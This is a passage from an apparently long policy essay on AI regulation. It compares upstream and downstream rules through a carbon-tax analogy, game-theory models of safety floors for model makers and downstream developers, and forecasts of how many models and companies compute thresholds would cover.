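Climate economists face a similar choice. A government can tax coal, oil and gas upstream, where companies extract or import them, or tax emissions downstream, where someone burns the fuel. Taxing the fuel involves far fewer taxpayers. *Upstream versus Downstream Implementation of Climate Policy* (Mansur, 2010) nevertheless finds that, in a simple model, regulating emissions at their source has the lowest overall cost because it gives polluters more ways to cut emissions. Both taxes reward a power station for burning less fuel or switching to a cleaner one, but an emissions tax also rewards it for capturing the gas before it leaves the chimney.

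Mansur then considers why these savings may not occur. Transaction costs can be higher when a regulator must deal with many small sources. Emissions can move to places the rule does not cover, which economists call *leakage*. Offsets, which are credits for cutting emissions elsewhere, also complicate the choice.

For carbon dioxide, the simpler upstream tax loses little. Suppose each tonne of a fuel releases *e* tonnes of carbon dioxide, whoever burns it. The two taxes then match when:

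tax per tonne of fuel = *e* × tax per tonne of carbon dioxide

The fuel's chemistry fixes *e*, so a government can tax mines and ports and still give every driver the right incentive without inspecting cars. The main exception is carbon capture, and the government could refund the tax to anyone who captures carbon.

A model has no equivalent of *e*, because the same weights can write a clinic's appointment letters, recommend a wrong dosage or help someone write malware. The harm depends heavily on who uses the model, for what purpose and with which safeguards, and training compute measures none of these. A charge on training would be the same for the appointment letters as for the malware, and it would give the clinic no reason to have a nurse check the answers. Such checks resemble carbon capture in that only a rule nearer the harm rewards them. For harms of this kind, Mansur's reasoning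 favours downstream control.

The comparison with fuel works better when the danger comes mainly from what the model can do. If a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, one malicious user among millions might be enough for a catastrophe, and a regulator would be unlikely to find that user in time. So the practical option is to limit the capability before release, even though this also inconveniences honest biologists.

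Leakage is a problem for AI too, and may be harder to stop. A country that taxes fuel can also tax imported fuel at the border, whereas an open-weight model from abroad arrives as a download. A government may have little power over a foreign developer that earns nothing in the country, but it still has authority over the local clinic or employer that uses the model.

### Fixed costs and inspections

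The number of parties a rule covers affects its cost and how well a regulator can enforce it. Two examples with invented figures illustrate how much.

Fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small firms. If a rule costs every firm $2 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 0.4% of its revenue on compliance, while a company with $10 million spends 20%. The larger company might not notice the expense, but the smaller one might close, sell itself to a competitor or ignore the rule. A revenue threshold such as California's $500 million avoids this problem by exempting the smaller company.

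A rule can cost a lot in total even if each firm pays little. If ten developers pay $2 million each, the rule costs $20 million. If 50,000 deployers pay $20,000 each, it costs $1 billion. The second rule might still be worthwhile, but it has to prevent fifty times as much harm as the first to break even. Calabresi and Melamed also treat the distribution of wealth as a separate reason for choosing one rule over another, so a legislature could reasonably reject a rule that is efficient overall but drives small firms out of business.

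A flat cost of $2 million is a pessimistic assumption for downstream duties. A clinic that only has to keep logs and name someone to oversee its chatbot would pay much less than a developer that has to test for dangerous capabilities. The objection is strongest against duties that require the same expert work from everyone, such as a full risk assessment.

The second example concerns enforcement. Suppose a regulator can carry out 100 inspections a year. It could inspect each of ten developers ten times. If it chose at random among 50,000 deployers instead, each would have a 0.2% chance of an inspection. To deter a firm that cares only about money, the expected fine must be at least as large as the gain from breaking the rule:

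chance of being caught × fine ≥ gain

If a deployer saves $20,000 by skipping its safety checks, and the chance of an inspection is 1 in 500, the fine must be at least $10 million to offset the saving, even if an inspection always reveals the violation. A firm with $10 million in revenue could not pay that. If it could pay at most $1 million, its expected fine would be only $2,000, a tenth of what it saved. Raising the legal maximum above $1 million would not increase that expected fine.

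These figures assume random inspections, which a sensible regulator would avoid, so they make downstream enforcement look worse than it has to be. If complaints or earlier incidents allowed the regulator to focus on the 500 riskiest deployers, each would have a 20% chance of inspection, and a fine of $100,000 would be enough. Registration and incident reporting are modest requirements, but they can make enforcement more effective by helping a regulator decide whom to inspect.

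The figures also make upstream enforcement look better than it is. Frequent inspections make detection likely, but a fine must still exceed the gain from a violation to deter it. California's SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that earned an extra $50 million by cutting one required assessment short could pay the maximum penalty and keep $49 million. The figures assume that inspectors understand what they are looking at, and inspecting a frontier developer takes much scarcer skills than inspecting a clinic. Neither example accounts for strategic responses, such as a developer doing less safety work because the law has made someone else responsible.

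### Rules for uses and rules for companies

The weakness of the fuel analogy is also the best argument for use-based rules. If the harm depends on the use, the law can regulate whoever uses AI to lend, hire or treat patients, regardless of who made the model, and leave developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, oppose relying on this approach for frontier AI but concede that a rule on financial trading could cover both a developer that trades with its own model and other companies that do the same.

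Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt, however, that use-based rules are less burdensome. Their main example is Texas's HB 1709, a bill under active consideration until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and larger deployers to write risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, banking, health care and other services. The bill's definition of a "decision" also covered smaller choices leading up to the final one. They argue that a small business advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment because the site's algorithm decided who saw the advertisement. They also expect such paperwork to push decisions about AI up to senior management, discouraging the small experiments through which firms learn to use a new technology.

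The advertising example is weaker than it looks. The paper acknowledges that the bill exempted small businesses that used AI and that a court might reject the reading as absurd. The example is still good evidence that legislators can easily draft a use-based rule too broadly, though they could avoid this particular problem by covering only systems that make the final decision or largely determine it.

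Their other objection is harder to answer with better drafting. Some of the dangers they worry about arise during training, as when a model learns to deceive people. Users usually could not detect such a problem, let alone fix it, and might be its victims. Legislators would also have to predict the dangerous uses of systems whose abilities are still changing. In Calabresi's terms, users are not the cheapest cost avoiders for these harms.

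Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the large companies that develop frontier AI. Their sample rule applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. They compare this with banking and insurance, where American law often regulates the institution because its products change quickly and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Drug regulation, by contrast, covers individual products, which change much more slowly.

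An entity-based rule can cover risks that do not come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two of its models might also be safe separately but dangerous together, for example if one is a capable autonomous agent and the other can explain how to make biological weapons. Regulators would also not have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, because the company could report on all of its systems at regular intervals and before any decision likely to increase the risk substantially.

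The obvious way for a company to avoid the rule is to divide its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that such a move would be easy to notice. This seems right for companies under common ownership. A spending test works less well for a company that produces a powerful model cheaply, for example by distillation. An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models.

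Ball and Ramakrishnan worry most that dangerous capabilities could spread to companies well behind the frontier, and they admit that they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so they suggest investing in defences for critical infrastructure. They leave narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, to other rules. Their argument is therefore a good reason to regulate frontier developers as companies, but it gives little guidance on the clinic's chatbot. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act combine a compute threshold with tests of company size. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a sensible intermediate step, although they doubt that training compute will remain a good guide to risk.

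### Three options for modified models

Downstream developers spend too little to meet an entity-based test, and a use-based rule may miss a general-purpose model that someone modifies and then publishes for any use. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers how governments that already regulate large developers should deal with the firms and individuals who modify those developers' models.

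Williams and colleagues cite research showing that small modifications can matter a great deal. Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they tested for improving a finished model raised its benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A firm could therefore make a model much more capable without coming near the European Commission's threshold of one-third of the original compute. In other experiments, researchers removed safety training at low cost, and some weakened it by accident while fine-tuning on harmless data. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that verifiable cases of real harm from modified models are "surprisingly scarce". They suggest, plausibly, that the link between a harm and a modification may be difficult to prove, but the scarcity is still a reason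 not to rush into regulating thousands of firms.

| Option | Main reasons for | Main reasons against |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate downstream developers directly | The regulator can act against a harmful modification; careful firms learn what the law expects | Many small and varied firms; high enforcement costs; firms may lack the access needed to find or fix a problem |
| Make upstream developers reduce the risk | Few regulated companies; builds on monitoring and restrictions that many already use | Weak for open-weight models; may encourage surveillance or bans on modification |
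| Rely on tort law and voluntary guidance | No new regulatory burden; tort law can deal with unforeseen harms | Small firms may ignore guidance; victims may struggle to prove fault; courts adapt slowly |

Direct regulation would not have to cover every downstream developer. Williams and colleagues discuss limiting its scope by the compute used for a modification, or by whether the firm has reason to believe that the modification created an unacceptable risk. Registration and brief documentation would cost firms relatively little, and regulators could use the information to judge whether stricter duties were necessary. A downstream firm might also be allowed to rely on the original developer's safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe, if it shows that its changes stay within the limits the argument assumes.

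If duties fall on upstream developers, they could screen customers, monitor fine-tuning, restrict certain changes and leave a safety margin in their tests for improvements that others might make. But a regulator might then have no power over the person who made a dangerous change. A developer could exploit this gap by setting up a subsidiary to fine-tune its model on data that the parent company is not allowed to use. A developer that fears penalties might also ban all modifications, including useful ones.

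Tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages, avoids burdening firms that harm nobody. Williams and colleagues suggest that governments could make it more useful by clarifying how it applies, or by presuming in some cases that a developer was responsible unless the developer shows otherwise. Contracts can still shift the cost downstream, because a developer's terms may require its customer to cover any damages. Another weakness, implied by Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's result, is that the developer and the downstream firm may both take too little care if each has reason to expect a court to blame the other.

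Williams and colleagues recommend combining the options in stages. Governments should publish voluntary guidance for both upstream and downstream developers now. When governments regulate upstream developers, they should require those developers to consider how others might modify their models and to add safeguards where feasible. Meanwhile, governments should track harms from modified models and regulate downstream developers directly only if serious problems remain.

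They also sketch a test for that later stage, to apply only to modifications of models the law already covers. A downstream developer would have duties if it knowingly altered the safeguards significantly or had other reasons to believe the change might create unacceptable risk. These could include a warning from the original developer, a large gain in a dangerous field or heavy use of compute. The downstream developer would then have to register and show either that the risk was acceptable or that it had taken effective measures to reduce it.

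This would exempt the small firm with the medical chatbot unless it had deliberately weakened the model's safeguards or had some other warning of serious danger, so the burden on ordinary businesses would be light. But the exemption depends on what the firm knows, and a firm that never tests its modified model has less reason to believe it is dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the same objection to rules that apply only once a developer finds a dangerous capability, since such rules reward developers for not looking. Requiring a short standard test after certain kinds of modification would reduce that incentive, but it would impose a small fixed cost on every firm that makes one.

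## A game-theory model of regulating model makers, downstream developers or both

When the law makes one company responsible for safety, another company in the supply chain may do less. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study this problem with a game, a simplified situation in which each player does whatever benefits it most, given how the others will respond. They find that a weak rule on downstream developers alone can make AI products less safe than no rule at all, while rules on both the model maker and the downstream developer can make products safer and both companies richer. These results are mathematically sound, but the weight legislators should give them depends on how well the game's assumptions match the industry.

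### The moves and the payoffs

The game has two companies, a model maker (G, for "generalist") and a downstream developer (D, for "domain specialist"). A single number, which starts at zero, measures safety. The game proceeds as follows:

1. The regulator announces two safety floors: θ_G for the model when it leaves the model maker, and θ_D for the finished product. A floor of zero means no rule.
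2. The companies agree how to split the revenue. The model maker gets a share δ, and the downstream developer gets the rest.
3. The model maker does enough safety work to bring the model to a level β₀, which must be at least θ_G.
4. The downstream developer raises the level to β₁, which must be at least θ_D.
5. The product goes on sale, and the companies divide the revenue.

Either company can quit when its turn comes, in which case both get nothing. Otherwise their payoffs are:

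U_G = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

U_D = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The first term in each line is the company's share of the revenue, which is r per unit of final safety. The second is the cost of its own safety work, which grows with the square of the work, so doing twice as much costs four times as much. The constants c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive the work is for each company. The downstream developer pays only for the safety it adds to what it received.

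### Solving the game backwards

The model maker has to predict what the downstream developer will do, so the solution starts with the last move. With no rule, the downstream developer adds (1 − δ)r / 2c₁ of safety, whatever level it started from, because at that point the next small improvement would cost as much as its share of the extra revenue. If the product is still below the floor θ_D, the developer must add more to reach it, and it quits if that would mean a loss.

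The model maker then compares two plans. It can act as if there were no rule and bring the model to δr / 2c₀, knowing that the downstream developer will add its usual amount on top. Or it can rely on the downstream developer's floor, θ_D. If the downstream developer has to reach θ_D anyway, extra work by the model maker only saves the downstream developer money and does not make the final product safer or more valuable. Under this second plan, the model maker therefore does as little as it can without breaking its own floor or making the downstream developer quit.

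The table gives the results when c₀, c₁ and r all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally.

| Rule | Safety after the model maker's work | Final safety | Model maker's payoff | Downstream developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Floor of 0.49 on the downstream developer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Floor of 1 on the downstream developer | 0.293 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
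| Floor of 0.5 on the model maker | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Floors of 0.5 on the model maker and 1 on the downstream developer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The model maker does best when only the downstream developer is regulated, and worst when only the model maker is. However, a floor of 0.25 or less on the model maker would not leave it worse off, because it does that much work anyway.

### Why a weak floor can backfire

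The table's second row shows what Laufer and colleagues call *backfiring*, where a safety floor leaves the final product less safe than it would be without one. With no rule, the model maker would have brought the model's safety to 0.25. Once the downstream developer has to reach 0.49, the model maker can do no safety work and the product will still be almost as safe as before. The model maker loses half of 0.01, or 0.005, in revenue and saves 0.0625 in costs.

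In this example, a floor on the downstream developer, θ_D, reduces safety if it is between 0.375 and 0.5. If the model maker does nothing and the downstream developer just meets the floor, the model maker's payoff is half of θ_D, which exceeds its payoff with no rule, 0.1875, whenever θ_D is above 0.375. Within that range, safety falls from 0.5 to the level of the floor, so a floor just above 0.375 cuts it by about a quarter. Lower floors have no effect. A floor of 0.5 or more cannot reduce safety, although the companies would abandon the product if the floor were above 2.

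Laufer and colleagues prove that such a zone exists for any positive r, c₀ and c₁, and for any fixed revenue share strictly between 0 and 1. Their proof shows that a floor just below the unregulated safety level always gives the model maker an incentive to do less safety work. The zone is narrower when the model maker's share is small, because the model maker then has less safety work to withdraw. The theorem does not show that backfiring is likely. A regulator can avoid it by setting the floor above the safety level companies already achieve, but may not know that level.

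Regulation can also backfire when there are several downstream firms. In a version with one model maker and three downstream developers, a floor of 1.2 on the downstream developers alone made two of the three products less safe and lowered the total safety of all three. Adding a floor of 0.8 on the model maker prevented this. In the simpler example in the table, a floor of 0.25 on the model maker would be enough. That floor only stops the model maker from doing less than it did before the law, so a legislature that mainly wants to regulate downstream could add it with little extra burden.

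### How two floors can benefit both companies

Without a rule, each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only part of the revenue it generates. Both would gain if both did more, but neither gains by doing more alone. They could promise each other extra effort, but the downstream developer moves last and would do better to break its promise once the model maker had done its part. Laufer and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. Safety floors for both companies act as a *commitment device* by making the promises legally binding.

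Suppose the law requires each company to add a small amount ε more than it would have without a rule, so that the floors are β₀ + ε for the model maker and β₁ + 2ε for the downstream developer, with β₀ and β₁ at their unregulated levels. The companies' payoffs then change by:

model maker: δrε − c₀ε²

downstream developer: (1 − δ)rε − c₁ε²

When ε is small, ε² is much smaller, so both changes are positive. This is the general commitment result, which also holds for every fixed share strictly between 0 and 1. In the table's example, each company gains most when ε is 0.25, which gives the floors of 0.5 and 1 in the last row. The gain falls back to zero at floors of 0.75 and 1.5, so a regulator that wants more safety than that will have to impose it on companies that would prefer no law.

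A floor of 1 on the downstream developer alone produces the same final safety level as the last row. But the total cost is higher, because the work is divided less evenly, and the downstream developer is left with no profit. The reasons for regulating both companies in this game are therefore lower cost and fairness, plus safety if the floor might be too low.

The game counts only the companies' payoffs as benefits. Harm to people from unsafe products, such as a patient getting a wrong dosage, matters only through the revenue that safer products earn. So a floor that leaves both companies worse off could still be worth having.

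### Testing the assumptions

The game-theory model's most doubtful assumption is that safety is a single number, which implies that either company can do the other's safety work. That may be reasonable for offensive language, which a model maker and a downstream developer can both train a model to avoid. It is much less reasonable for outdated dosage tables or help with making a pathogen, since only one of the two companies is well placed to prevent each. If neither company can do the other's safety work, the model maker has less scope to leave its share to the downstream developer.

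Laufer and colleagues partly relaxed this assumption by adding a second quality, performance, which also earns revenue and costs money, though safety was still a single number. They solved 49,686 versions of this game by computer, varying the floors and the revenue share, and again found that regulation backfired when the floor on the downstream developer was just below the unregulated level. Floors of 0.5 and 1 again gave the highest combined payoff. When they regulated only the downstream developer, the model maker often worked on performance alone and left safety to the downstream developer.

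The result also depends on the revenue share, which the table holds at one half. The companies in the game bargain after they learn the rule, so they could agree on a different split. In the example that Laufer and colleagues use to prove that backfiring can occur, the floor is also 0.49, and the companies choose the split that maximises their combined payoff. The model maker's share rises to about 88%, and it brings the model's safety to 0.245, nearly as much as with no rule. Final safety is still 0.49, but the model maker no longer leaves all the work to its partner. Under the same formulas, this bargaining narrows the range of floors that backfire to between about 0.44 and 0.5, because for lower floors the companies earn more by agreeing on a share that keeps the model maker working. Backfiring therefore looks like a larger problem where the terms are hard to renegotiate.

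The game also assumes that both companies obey the law or leave the market. If the model maker added no safety because it expected its partner to meet the floor of 0.49, and the partner ignored the law and added only its usual 0.25, final safety would be 0.25, half the level with no rule. If the model maker also had to meet a floor of 0.5, the same violation would leave safety at 0.75. Poor enforcement downstream is therefore a reason to keep some duty on the model maker.

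No company in the game pays a fixed compliance cost. Under the floor of 0.49, the downstream developer's payoff is 0.0049, so even a tiny fee for a lawyer or an audit would make it quit unless the model maker did slightly more safety work. In the game, the model maker would do that work to keep its only partner. A real model maker with thousands of customers would probably not adjust its model to save one small firm. Fixed costs therefore make a floor on downstream developers alone worse than the table suggests, and they also reduce the gains from regulating both.

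The game has no malicious users. The downstream developer can add safety but cannot remove it, and customers always pay more for a safer product. Someone who fine-tunes a model to help with fraud wants to remove safety, so the game cannot predict how a safety floor would affect that person.

The game also fits open-weight models badly, because a company that gives its model away may receive no share of what others earn from it. If that share, δ, is zero, the model maker does no safety work even without a rule, so a downstream floor cannot backfire by discouraging it. Any floor on the model maker would impose a cost with no revenue to cover it, so in the game the company would not release the model. That prediction is too strong, because real companies publish models for other reasons, such as reputation.

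*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) includes reputation and lets the model maker choose how open to be. The regulator decides how open a model must be to count as open source and charges makers of less open models a penalty. With no rule, the maker generally keeps a high-performing model closed and opens a weaker one at least partly, so that downstream developers will improve it. The model's initial performance also determines whether a larger penalty or a stricter definition changes the release decision more. The game measures performance, not safety, so it cannot show whether a safety floor would work for open weights. It suggests, though, that exempting open models from a rule could change which models companies publish, a response the earlier game leaves out.

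### A rival game with no backfiring

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a different conclusion about weak rules. It models one provider that serves several competing downstream firms. Safety work means collecting more training data, which lowers the chance of an accident. The downstream firms bear the cost of accidents, and the provider benefits from safety because it can charge more for a safer model. In this game, a minimum safety level for either the provider or the downstream firms never reduces the safety work that goes into the final product.

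The main reason is that downstream firms in Tsoy's model aim for a target level of safety, whereas in Laufer and colleagues' model they add a fixed amount to whatever they receive. To take invented numbers, suppose a downstream firm wants safety worth 1,000 training examples and the provider's work is worth 300. The firm collects the other 700. If the provider did nothing, the firm would collect all 1,000, so total safety would not fall. Requiring the firm to reach a total of at least 900 would have no effect, while requiring 1,200 would raise total safety to 1,200.

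A floor on the provider has a weaker effect here than in the other game. If it raises the provider's contribution from 300 to 600, the firm cuts its own from 700 to 400, so the total stays at 1,000. The rule improves the final product only if it pushes the provider past 1,000. Tsoy still finds that a moderate floor on the provider increases the industry's combined profit as long as the downstream firms are doing some safety work. The provider's work benefits every firm, but it receives only part of that benefit in fees, so it does too little without a floor. Making the provider liable for accidents does not change the analysis much.

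The models also differ in when the companies bargain. In Tsoy's model, the provider bargains over fees after it has done its safety work, so a provider that does less of it gets less money. In the game of Laufer and colleagues, the companies agree on the split before either starts. Tsoy attributes the backfiring result to that game's quadratic costs and its failure to model downstream competition and bargaining directly. For a general-purpose model that already exists when customers sign up, Tsoy's order of events seems more realistic, though most small customers pay a list price and do not bargain.

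Tsoy's game assumes perfect enforcement, leaves out open-weight models and excludes catastrophic risks, so it has little bearing on the harms that frontier laws target. Very strict floors can also make downstream firms refuse the model or drive the provider out of the market. Neither game has been fitted to data on real companies. Researchers could investigate a practical question for legislators, which is whether firms that build on a model with weaker safeguards add enough of their own to compensate.

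### Policies that target price and quality

Some economic policies affect the same two layers without setting safety floors. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* models two competing firms that rely on one model provider for fine-tuning. It compares policies that increase competition between the downstream firms with subsidies for the provider's computing costs. Stronger price competition lowers prices but gives firms less reason to pay for fine-tuning, so it helps consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive enough. Subsidies are worth their cost to the public only when computing and data preparation costs are low and the subsidy is not too generous. Policies that make firms compete harder on quality, such as bans on exaggerated claims about AI products, always help consumers in this game but reduce the downstream firms' profits. These findings concern *consumer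 surplus*, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, which doesn't account for harm to other people, such as fraud committed with a chatbot's help.

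## How many companies and models each rule would cover

The games described above have one model maker and at most a few downstream firms. In practice, about a dozen companies had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, while the largest model repository holds more than two million models. This gap is the main practical argument for upstream control. However, the number of companies is growing quickly, and it can be several times larger or smaller depending on how a law defines its targets.

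### Models above each compute threshold

The research institute Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates used at least 10^25 FLOP in training, the level at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Twelve developers made them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33, and the other nine developers include Meta, the French company Mistral, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 are listed above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so today's totals are higher.

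Few developers publish their training compute. Where Epoch knows a model's size and training data, or the chips and time its developer used, it can calculate the figure much as the European Commission does. Otherwise it usually estimates compute from benchmark scores, which is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In Epoch's own test, this method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B over the threshold at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is under it. Epoch rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and it names another 22 models that might be over the threshold.

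Regulators can get better numbers by requiring developers to report their models. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, according to the Commission's *Article 52* page. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which should eventually provide an official count.

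For future years there are only forecasts. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, work from the supply of compute down to the number of models:

1. They project how much compute the world will use for AI each year. Their median growth rate, about 4.1 times a year, combines an analyst's estimate of 3.4 with a historical rate of 6.3 and gives the lower figure three times the weight.
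2. They assume that 40% of this compute trains publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
3. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In past data, a group of models ten times as large as another received roughly 8 to 13 times as much compute in total. Models within tenfold of the largest took 90% of the compute in 2023.
4. They assume that the year's largest run uses between about 5% and 50% of all training compute, then add models of random size to each group until its compute runs out.

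They repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different random values. The table gives the median and, in brackets, the range that contains 90% of the results.

| Models covered | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, all years | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, all years | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
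| Above 10^27 FLOP, all years | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Within tenfold of the largest run, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

The first three rows are running totals, while the last counts only each year's new models. Counting only new models, the medians imply about 48 above 10^25 FLOP in 2028, compared with 15 near the frontier. A regulator's workload therefore grows every year under a fixed threshold, but not under one that moves with the largest training run.

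The steadiness of the last row is less of a discovery than it seems. A rough formula reproduces it:

number of models near the frontier ≈ 0.9 ÷ (0.4 × s)

Here *s* is the largest run's share of the year's training compute, 0.9 is the share that goes to models within tenfold of it, and 0.4 is a plausible average size for those models relative to the largest. The formula doesn't include total compute, so growth in compute doesn't change the count. With *s* at 16%, the middle of the values Kumar and Manning draw, the formula gives 14 models. Ninety percent of their draws fall between 6% and 41%, which give about 37 and 6 models, close to the range in the table. The forecast thus mostly follows from one assumption about how concentrated the industry will be. Kumar and Manning made low values of *s* more likely than in the past because they expect more companies to reach the frontier. If two or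 three companies pull away instead, the count could fall to around five.

Kumar and Manning tested their model on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within its 90% range. They call this considerable evidence for the forecasts, but it seems weaker than that, since they took their assumptions from data for 2017 to 2023 and some of the ranges are wide. For 2023, the range was 36 to 128 models above 10^23 FLOP, and the true number was 54. The result for the end of 2024 is more encouraging, since they forecast 23 models above 10^25 FLOP and Epoch had found 24.

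A second forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), projects the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, then assumes that the compute of other models will be distributed below it as it has been in the past. Its central estimate is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, not far from Kumar and Manning's 24. The estimate falls to 10 in its pessimistic scenario for AI investment and rises to 80 in its optimistic one. By 2030 the central estimate passes 200, with scenarios from 61 to 528. The agreement between the two forecasts is only weak evidence that they are right, because both use Epoch's database of notable models.

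That database leaves out most small models. To qualify, a model must be heavily cited, expensive, widely used, state of the art or historically important. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and it considered 156 of them notable. The AI Act's lighter duties for developers begin at about 10^23 FLOP, so they may already apply to several hundred models. Neither forecast counts fine-tuned versions separately, but both include models that a given law might not cover, such as Chinese models not offered in Europe.

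Laws bind companies, and there are fewer companies than models. Epoch's list has 2.75 models for every developer. At the same ratio, 165 models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028 would mean about 60 companies, and 81 models above 10^26 FLOP would mean about 30. The true figures could easily be lower, since established developers keep releasing more models. A national regulator could still manage 60 companies, although that is more than the "handful" that supporters of the FRONTIER Act describe.

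### How concentrated the rest of the supply chain is

Compute thresholds don't show how many chip sellers, cloud hosts or deployers a layered regime would reach. Cen and colleagues provide the widest view of those layers. They searched the web month by month from November 2022 for deals involving any of 36 large model providers. A language model then extracted links between organisations, including supply contracts, investments and partnerships, from more than 13,000 documents. Of 50 links the researchers checked at random, 45 were correct, one had the wrong status, and four could not be verified because their sources were no longer available.

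They measure concentration in two ways. The *Gini coefficient* is 0 if every company has the same number of links and 1 if a single company has them all. The *Herfindahl-Hirschman index*, or HHI, is the sum of every company's squared share. Ten companies with a tenth of the links each would have an HHI of 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the number of companies with equal shares that would produce the same concentration, in this case ten.

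| Type of link | Companies | Gini | Links held by the top 10% | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 86% | 18 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71% | 38 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 85% | 28 |
| All links | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80% | 51 |

Compute and hardware are the most concentrated by both measures. Within that part of the network, Nvidia connects to 165 organisations outside its own cluster of frequent partners, and its nearest rival, AMD, connects to 48. A duty on chip sellers would begin with one dominant company. The cloud layer is more varied. Smaller hosts such as Crusoe, GMI Cloud and IREN rank near the top among organisations that mostly supply others, which suggests that a know-your-customer rule aimed only at the best-known hosts would miss some important suppliers.

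Cen and colleagues warn that their coverage is best around the large model providers they started from. It also leans towards English-language news and misses private deals. The starting list probably makes the industry look more concentrated than it is, because every search included one of the same 36 names, and those companies would collect many links even in a more evenly divided industry. Counting all links equally has the opposite effect, since a chip order worth billions of dollars counts as much as a small partnership. Cen and colleagues expect that revenue figures would show a more concentrated market. The companies in the table include buyers, so 740 is not the number of firms that sell or host computing power.

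The trend in concentration is less clear than its current level. Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising, and the Gini coefficient and the share of the top 10% have both increased since late 2023. But the equivalent number of equal companies has also risen, which normally means a market is becoming less concentrated. All three can rise together if many newcomers arrive with one or two links each while the business at the top spreads over a few more firms. In that case, a rule for the largest companies would still cover most of the activity, while a rule for everyone would have to reach a growing number of minor firms.

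The numbers are much larger further downstream. Hugging Face has two million models, roughly 60,000 for each model on Epoch's list, though many are probably copies or small variations that hardly anyone uses. One indication of how many organisations take an interest in downstream duties is that more than 180 had signed the voluntary code for the AI Act's transparency rules on AI-generated content when enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. That is 15 times the number of developers on Epoch's list, and it counts only organisations that chose to sign.

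### When one company owns several layers

One company can operate at several layers of the supply chain, so the number of layers a rule covers can differ from the number of companies. The Next Web reported that Nvidia, the dominant chip seller, confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face, the best-known model repository, for $12.93 billion and promised to keep the site open. Nvidia also develops models and has one, Nemotron-4 340B, on Epoch's list.

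Cen and colleagues still list Nvidia and Hugging Face separately, with 1,163 and 254 links. Together they would probably overtake Google, which leads with 1,345. Google already trains frontier models and rents out computers. Elon Musk's companies have combined in a similar way, as xAI bought the social network X in 2025 and SpaceX bought xAI in 2026.

The Nvidia deal leaves a regulator with one fewer company to deal with but the same duties, because selling chips and hosting models still call for different checks by different staff. The deal could have a larger effect under a rule that exempts small firms. If the rule counts affiliates' revenue, as the FRONTIER Act does, a repository that might have qualified as small on its own would lose the exemption once Nvidia owned it.

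The deal also affects how far a regulator can rely on the repository as a gatekeeper. Nvidia profits when people run more models on its chips, which gives it a reason to leave popular but risky models online. It could also favour its own models over those of rivals, the same conflict of interest a developer has when it polices its competitors. These possibilities are not evidence of misconduct, but they strengthen the case for outside review when the site removes a model. A common owner could in principle match chip customers with model downloads, but the benefit is probably small because most people who download a model rent their chips from a cloud host or bought a computer in a shop, and Nvidia does not know who they are.

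A sensible layered regime would therefore assign duties by activity, so that whoever hosts weights, for example, would have the duties that come with hosting. Those duties would still apply after a merger. A regulator could also estimate its workload better from the number of activities than from the number of corporate owners.

### Which feature of a company or model should trigger the rule

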